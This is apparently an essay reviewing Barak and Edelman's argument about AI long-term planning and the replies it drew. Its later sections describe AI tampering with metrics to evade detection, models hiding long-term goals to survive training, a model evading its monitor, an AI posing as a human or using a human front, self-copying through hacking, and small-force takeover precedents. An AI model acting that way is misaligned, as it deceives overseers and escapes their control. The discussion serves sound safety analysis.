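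The better forecaster's advantage is greatest at intermediate horizons, as a simple example shows. Suppose a forecast's error doubles every two days until it reaches 1, at which point the forecast is useless. One forecaster starts with an error of 1/64 and the other with 1/8. At first both forecasts are good, and their errors differ by about 0.11. After six days the weaker forecast is useless and the better one has an error of only 1/8, so the gap is 0.875. After 12 days both are useless and the gap is zero.

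Researchers have no equations that show how far ahead politics can be predicted, so they have to measure it. Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that are too easy or too hard and concentrate on those where effort is likely to improve the forecast. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner report that the accuracy of experts' political predictions declined towards chance about five years ahead.

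The later study *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) had more mixed results. It scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Specialist knowledge can therefore improve forecasts decades ahead when the subject changes slowly and leaves signs, as a weapons programme does. A strategist could look for plans that depend on such developments.

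AI systems have come close to the best human forecasters on short-range questions. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute used results from its ForecastBench benchmark to project that language models would match superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, in about November 2026, with a plausible range of December 2025 to January 2028. An AI system has since won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on current events that lasts a few months. One win could be partly due to luck, and such short contests don't measure how well anyone can predict the next decade.

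Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think chess, where computers far outperform people, is unusual, and that in most real tasks some error remains however capable the forecaster is. Beating individual entrants in a tournament does not show that an AI can beat a well-equipped team. The prediction will have been wrong if AI forecasters far outperform such teams over the next few years.

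But a strategist may not need distant forecasts. An investor who predicts next month slightly better than everyone else can profit every month, and as the contest with a 51 per cent success rate showed, a small advantage can become decisive if the stakes are small and the contest is long. An agent that keeps correcting its course can also control what it cannot predict. The limits on forecasting therefore weaken a plan fixed years in advance much more than they weaken a long series of good short-term decisions.

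### Whether gains fade into noise

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that Barak and Edelman misapply chaos theory. A chaotic system moves within a limited range of states, so in the long run its starting point no longer helps predict its state, and only the average frequency of each state is predictable. Wealth and technology are not confined to such a range on the timescales that concern people. Economies have grown for a long time without settling into a fixed pattern, so an early gain can last and grow.

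Compound growth shows how much a small, lasting advantage can matter. If two investors start with the same sum and one earns 5 per cent a year while the other earns 3 per cent, the first has about 2.6 times as much after 50 years. Random fluctuations might change this ratio, but they don't generally tend to bring it back to one.

In a comment listed in *All of boazbarak's Comments + Replies*, Barak answered that growth is part of the predictable future, which a fairly simple rule captures about as well as a complex one. He said the rest becomes noise over long periods, and that noise generally degrades complex rules more than simple ones. He pointed to theorems about functions whose inputs are all yes or no.

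Suppose a plan depends on 101 such facts, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the planner gets each one wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the right decision depends on whether most answers are yes, the planner decides correctly about 94 per cent of the time. If the right decision depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, one mistake reverses it, and the planner decides correctly only about 57 per cent of the time. An elaborate plan in which every detail matters resembles the odd-or-even case.

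Kosoy was not persuaded and asked for a more rigorous version of the claim. She added that processes in the world run at many different speeds, so a planner can settle the slow matters first and the quick ones later. A company could use population trends to choose a country for its factory, then choose a site, and later the staff, without needing a single plan that covers every detail.

The example of the two investors supports part of each position. Kosoy is right that an early advantage can last, but people can understand the strategy of saving money at a higher rate of return. The remaining dispute is whether finding the higher return takes unusual ability. Buying an index fund does not, but deciding which of a dozen immature technologies to develop very well might.

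### What leaders' test scores show

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to long-term success, companies and countries would choose leaders from the top 0.1 per cent in tests of that ability. They cite Dal Bó and colleagues' data on Swedish men, who took a cognitive test for the army.

| Occupation | Score in standard deviations above average | Annual earnings in kronor |
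|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Doctors score higher on ability than the chief executives of large companies but earn a third as much. Among chief executives, though, scores rise steadily with company size, as one would expect if ability helps.

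One commenter pointed out that moderate averages are also normal when a job requires several qualities at once. Suppose boards choose people who are three standard deviations above average in overall suitability. If these people average 0.85 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, its correlation with suitability is 0.85/3, or about 0.28. Cognitive ability then matters, but much less than charm, energy, experience and connections combined. On the same assumptions, a candidate who was average in the other qualities would need a cognitive score nearly 11 standard deviations above average to be equally suitable. No person has such a score, and nobody knows whether ability would keep counting at the same rate that far out. The Swedish figures are equally consistent with steady returns to ability and with returns that vanish just beyond the human range.

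Edelman, who posts on LessWrong as benedelman, agreed that the point about chief executives "might be the weakest in the article". He said good evidence on intelligence and long-term planning is very hard to find. But he added that even if greater intelligence did make chief executives better, short-term AI tools might provide the same benefit.

Another participant in the discussion cited *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018), which also uses the Swedish data. It found that the median chief executive of a large company is in the top 5 per cent of the population on a combination of cognitive ability, other psychological traits and height. Pay rises almost linearly with these traits, though the correlation is fairly weak. The participant also doubted that Sweden is typical, because an American estimate puts the average ability of 12.9 million managers above that of the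 heads of large Swedish firms.

American data suggest stronger selection for cognitive ability at the very top. Wai and Rindermann (2015) examined 1,991 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies at four points between 1996 and 2014. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How smart are CEOs anyway?* (2015), between 37.5 and 41 per cent had attended an elite school and were therefore probably in the top 1 per cent for cognitive ability. But attendance is an imperfect substitute for a test, since wealth and family connections also help people get into these schools.

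Whether leaders matter is a separate question from how clever they are. The participant who cited the Swedish study also said that research has firmly established that some chief executives consistently do better than others. For countries, *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) found that economic growth changed after national leaders died in office of natural causes or in accidents, most clearly in autocracies, where fewer people can overrule a leader. Because chance determined when these leaders died, this is good evidence that individuals influence outcomes. But the effect could come from a leader's priorities, honesty or choice of ministers as easily as from foresight.

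People may also refuse to follow someone who thinks too far beyond them. Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders* reports that groups with more intelligent leaders tend to do better by objective measures, but that people perceive leaders with an IQ above 120 as less effective, whatever their results. Barak expects people to be even more suspicious of an AI, so it would have to be vastly better than a human leader before they trusted it with the job. Kosoy replied that the AI could pose as a person, or give instructions to a human front who enjoyed the money and status.

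### Persuasion

Either way of getting around distrust requires influence over people. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence adds much to this influence, and compare exerting it to getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. Several readers thought the example proved the opposite. A person is far better than another dog at getting the bone, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something tastier. An adult can also understand promises, arguments and threats, which gives a persuader more ways to influence them.

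Newer evidence counts against the essay here. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. If people were already near the limit of persuasion, the professionals should not have lost by so much.

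A donation is a single decision, though. Anyone trying to gain lasting control has to keep supporters for years while rivals, journalists and friends urge those supporters to leave. Narayanan and Kapoor predict only that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Giving to charity costs money, but donors may well be glad they gave, so the preprint does not clearly contradict this prediction. A fairer test would measure how many people regret their decision a month later.

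### Help from short-term AI

In Barak and Edelman's scenario, people could use short-term AI to build software that is provably free of certain faults, which would make hacking harder. These defences would also work against human criminals, so they would be worth having even if no AI ever turned hostile. An AI's proposals would also be easier to check than to invent, just as undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took generations of physicists to discover.

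Kosoy doubted that people could define the defenders' tasks well enough. A proof that a program is secure assumes that the hardware works as described, but an attacker may exploit a fault in the chip. In biology, specifying what "secure" means is even harder. Barak replied that specialists already catalogue and score software vulnerabilities. He expects a continuing contest in which both sides have AI tools and neither wins outright.

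Competition might also push companies towards AI systems with long-term goals. One commenter supposed that these systems had only a slight advantage over short-term ones, equal to the gain from 50 per cent more computing power. Nearly every company might then adopt them, even if people with short-term tools could have resisted a single such system. Barak and Edelman's argument requires that short-term systems be nearly as useful and that enough people be willing to accept the remaining difference.

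An AI with no advantage in long-term planning could still use short plans in areas where it is better. Another commenter suggested that it might use its engineering skill to break into computers and copy itself. Barak answers such concerns by saying that this AI would be one more deceptive actor in a world that already has many. That is reassuring if its other abilities roughly match those of its opponents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have got far by taking opportunities one step at a time, though people did discover and stop them.

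### Whether short tasks can produce long-term goals

The most detailed reply came from Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. He agreed that short, well-defined decisions will probably be where AI has the greatest advantage, and he too doubted the story of an AI that outwits humanity with an impossibly intricate plan. But he thought developers might create long-term goals by accident. One of his two scenarios goes like this:

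1. A company trains an AI programmer on results it can measure quickly, such as users' complaints in the first hour after a release.
2. The AI learns to improve the measurements as well as the software, for instance by deleting error reports.
3. Weeks later, the company discovers some of the tampering and trains the AI not to do it.
4. The AI either stops tampering or learns to tamper only in ways that the company will not discover later.

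An AI that takes the latter course has to consider what people will find out in the future, so the company's attempt to correct the AI has lengthened its planning horizon. Selecting among systems can also favour longer horizons. Suppose 5 per cent of candidate systems have long-term goals and behave well in order to survive, and the other 95 per cent tamper whenever it benefits them. If each round of checks removes 90 per cent of the tamperers, the share with long-term goals rises to 34 per cent after one round and 84 per cent after two. Honest systems would survive too, so the danger depends on how common they are among the candidates.

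In Christiano's other scenario, which needs no late discoveries, an AI happens to acquire a long-term goal during training. It then has a reason to score well, because otherwise training would change the goal, so its behaviour looks like that of an AI that only wants a good score. He guessed that there was a 40 per cent chance of serious trouble from tampering if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022, though he called that figure a wild guess. He guessed that the chance of serious trouble from goals hidden in this way was 25 per cent.

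Edelman thought companies would notice the tampering because some of it would fail and cost them money, so they would treat it like shoddy accounting or a disloyal employee. Christiano had told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the comparison with a bad employee was "not that bad". But another participant thought most of the harm would fall on society, as it does when doctors overuse antibiotics. Each company would have a reason to apply whatever training made the visible problem disappear, and regulators might even require it.

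Edelman also expected training to favour suitable short-term goals over distant ones. He argued that an AI with such a short-term goal learns how to score well from all its training, whereas one with a distant goal has to work out afresh in each task that a good score serves its purpose. He added that distant goals would have to emerge almost every time to refute the essay, since people could otherwise use the systems that lacked them. Christiano agreed that occasional failures would be much less dangerous. However, developers might be unable to tell the two kinds of system apart, and might keep whichever worked best.

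In the MONA study's loan experiment, the ordinarily trained model learned to evade its monitor, which supports the early part of his first scenario. The experiment does not show a model acquiring a goal that lasts beyond its task.

In an exchange collected in *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, Sam Marks imagined an AI that blurs the line between short-term and long-term systems. It learns to write ten-year business plans by imitating human ones, and its only goal is a high score on the plan it is currently writing. It would not scheme to gain power, but if following its plans gave it enough power, it might suddenly use that power to alter its own score. Edelman thought this was closer to a long-term agent, and asked why a planner good enough to foresee the opportunity would not prepare for it. Marks replied that the benefit of preparing would come only after the current task, and the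 AI's goal covers only that task. An AI can therefore be dangerous without a long-term motive if someone else gives it power.

### How reinforcement learning has changed the argument

Some of Barak and Edelman's premises are out of date. In 2022 they wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very little success outside games and other simple settings, and that the most exciting advances came from other methods. Developers now routinely use it to train language models to reason, write code and operate tools. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised one model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

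The essay also suggests that even chess may not need reinforcement learning, because recent versions of Stockfish beat programs that were trained with it. But Stockfish's developers credit the data that trained its neural network to the Leela project, which uses reinforcement learning, so some of Stockfish's ability comes indirectly from that method.

Barak and Edelman had a mathematical reason for their pessimism. If an agent is rewarded only at the end of a task, and each step carries a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake, only 0.004 per cent of attempts at a 1,000-step task reach the reward, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, 37 per cent of attempts reach it. The reasoning is sound, but a modern language model learns a great deal from text before reinforcement learning begins. It therefore starts with a much lower error rate than an agent that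 knows nothing, and can learn from much longer tasks.

They also argued that training on short objectives doesn't teach a model to accept a loss now for a gain later. GPT-3, an early language model, learned only to predict the next token. It could have accepted a few bad predictions at the start and written "blah" over and over to make the rest of its text easier to predict, but it did not. Developers no longer train agents only to predict the next token. When a model receives one reward for a whole programming task, training reinforces early steps that help only at the end.

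The essay's point about practice has held up better. A coding agent can attempt the same task thousands of times, but nobody can rerun a merger, an election or a war. Training on tasks that take hours may also produce goals that end with the task. The essay is therefore more outdated on how well AI can learn to act than on whether it can learn multi-year strategy.

### Conquests by small forces

History offers a few cases in which tiny groups gained control of large societies. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses three of them:

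- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan fell in 1521.
- Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men.
- Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 for Portugal, with forces that were small for the trade routes they came to dominate.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with few resources, little initial knowledge of the region, and technology and cunning that are better than its opponents' but not vastly better. If that is right, an AI might not need an enormous advantage to do the same.

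Historians attribute much of the Spaniards' success to other causes. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall (2003) stresses disease, divisions among the local peoples, and steel weapons. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac a few months before the final siege. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local allies fought alongside the Spaniards. In Peru, Pizarro arrived just after a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother.

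Disease explains much less of Albuquerque's success, because the people he fought had long been in contact with the rest of Asia, Africa and Europe. His ships and guns mattered more, and he too had local allies. After readers pressed him on disease, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption.

Finding allies can be a strategic skill. Cortés recognised that the Tlaxcalans hated the Aztecs and made use of it. But the Tlaxcalans had plans of their own and used the Spaniards against an old enemy, so the alliance was not solely the result of his manipulation. Cortés also did not follow a plan worked out in advance. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses, and he recovered by improvising. His story is better evidence for the value of experience and quick adaptation than for the value of planning far ahead.

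Kokotajlo also chose cases in which the small force won. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, who defeated him and recruited most of his men. In 1528 Narváez led about 300 men into Florida. He had weapons similar to those of Cortés and knew what Cortés had achieved, but only four of the men survived.
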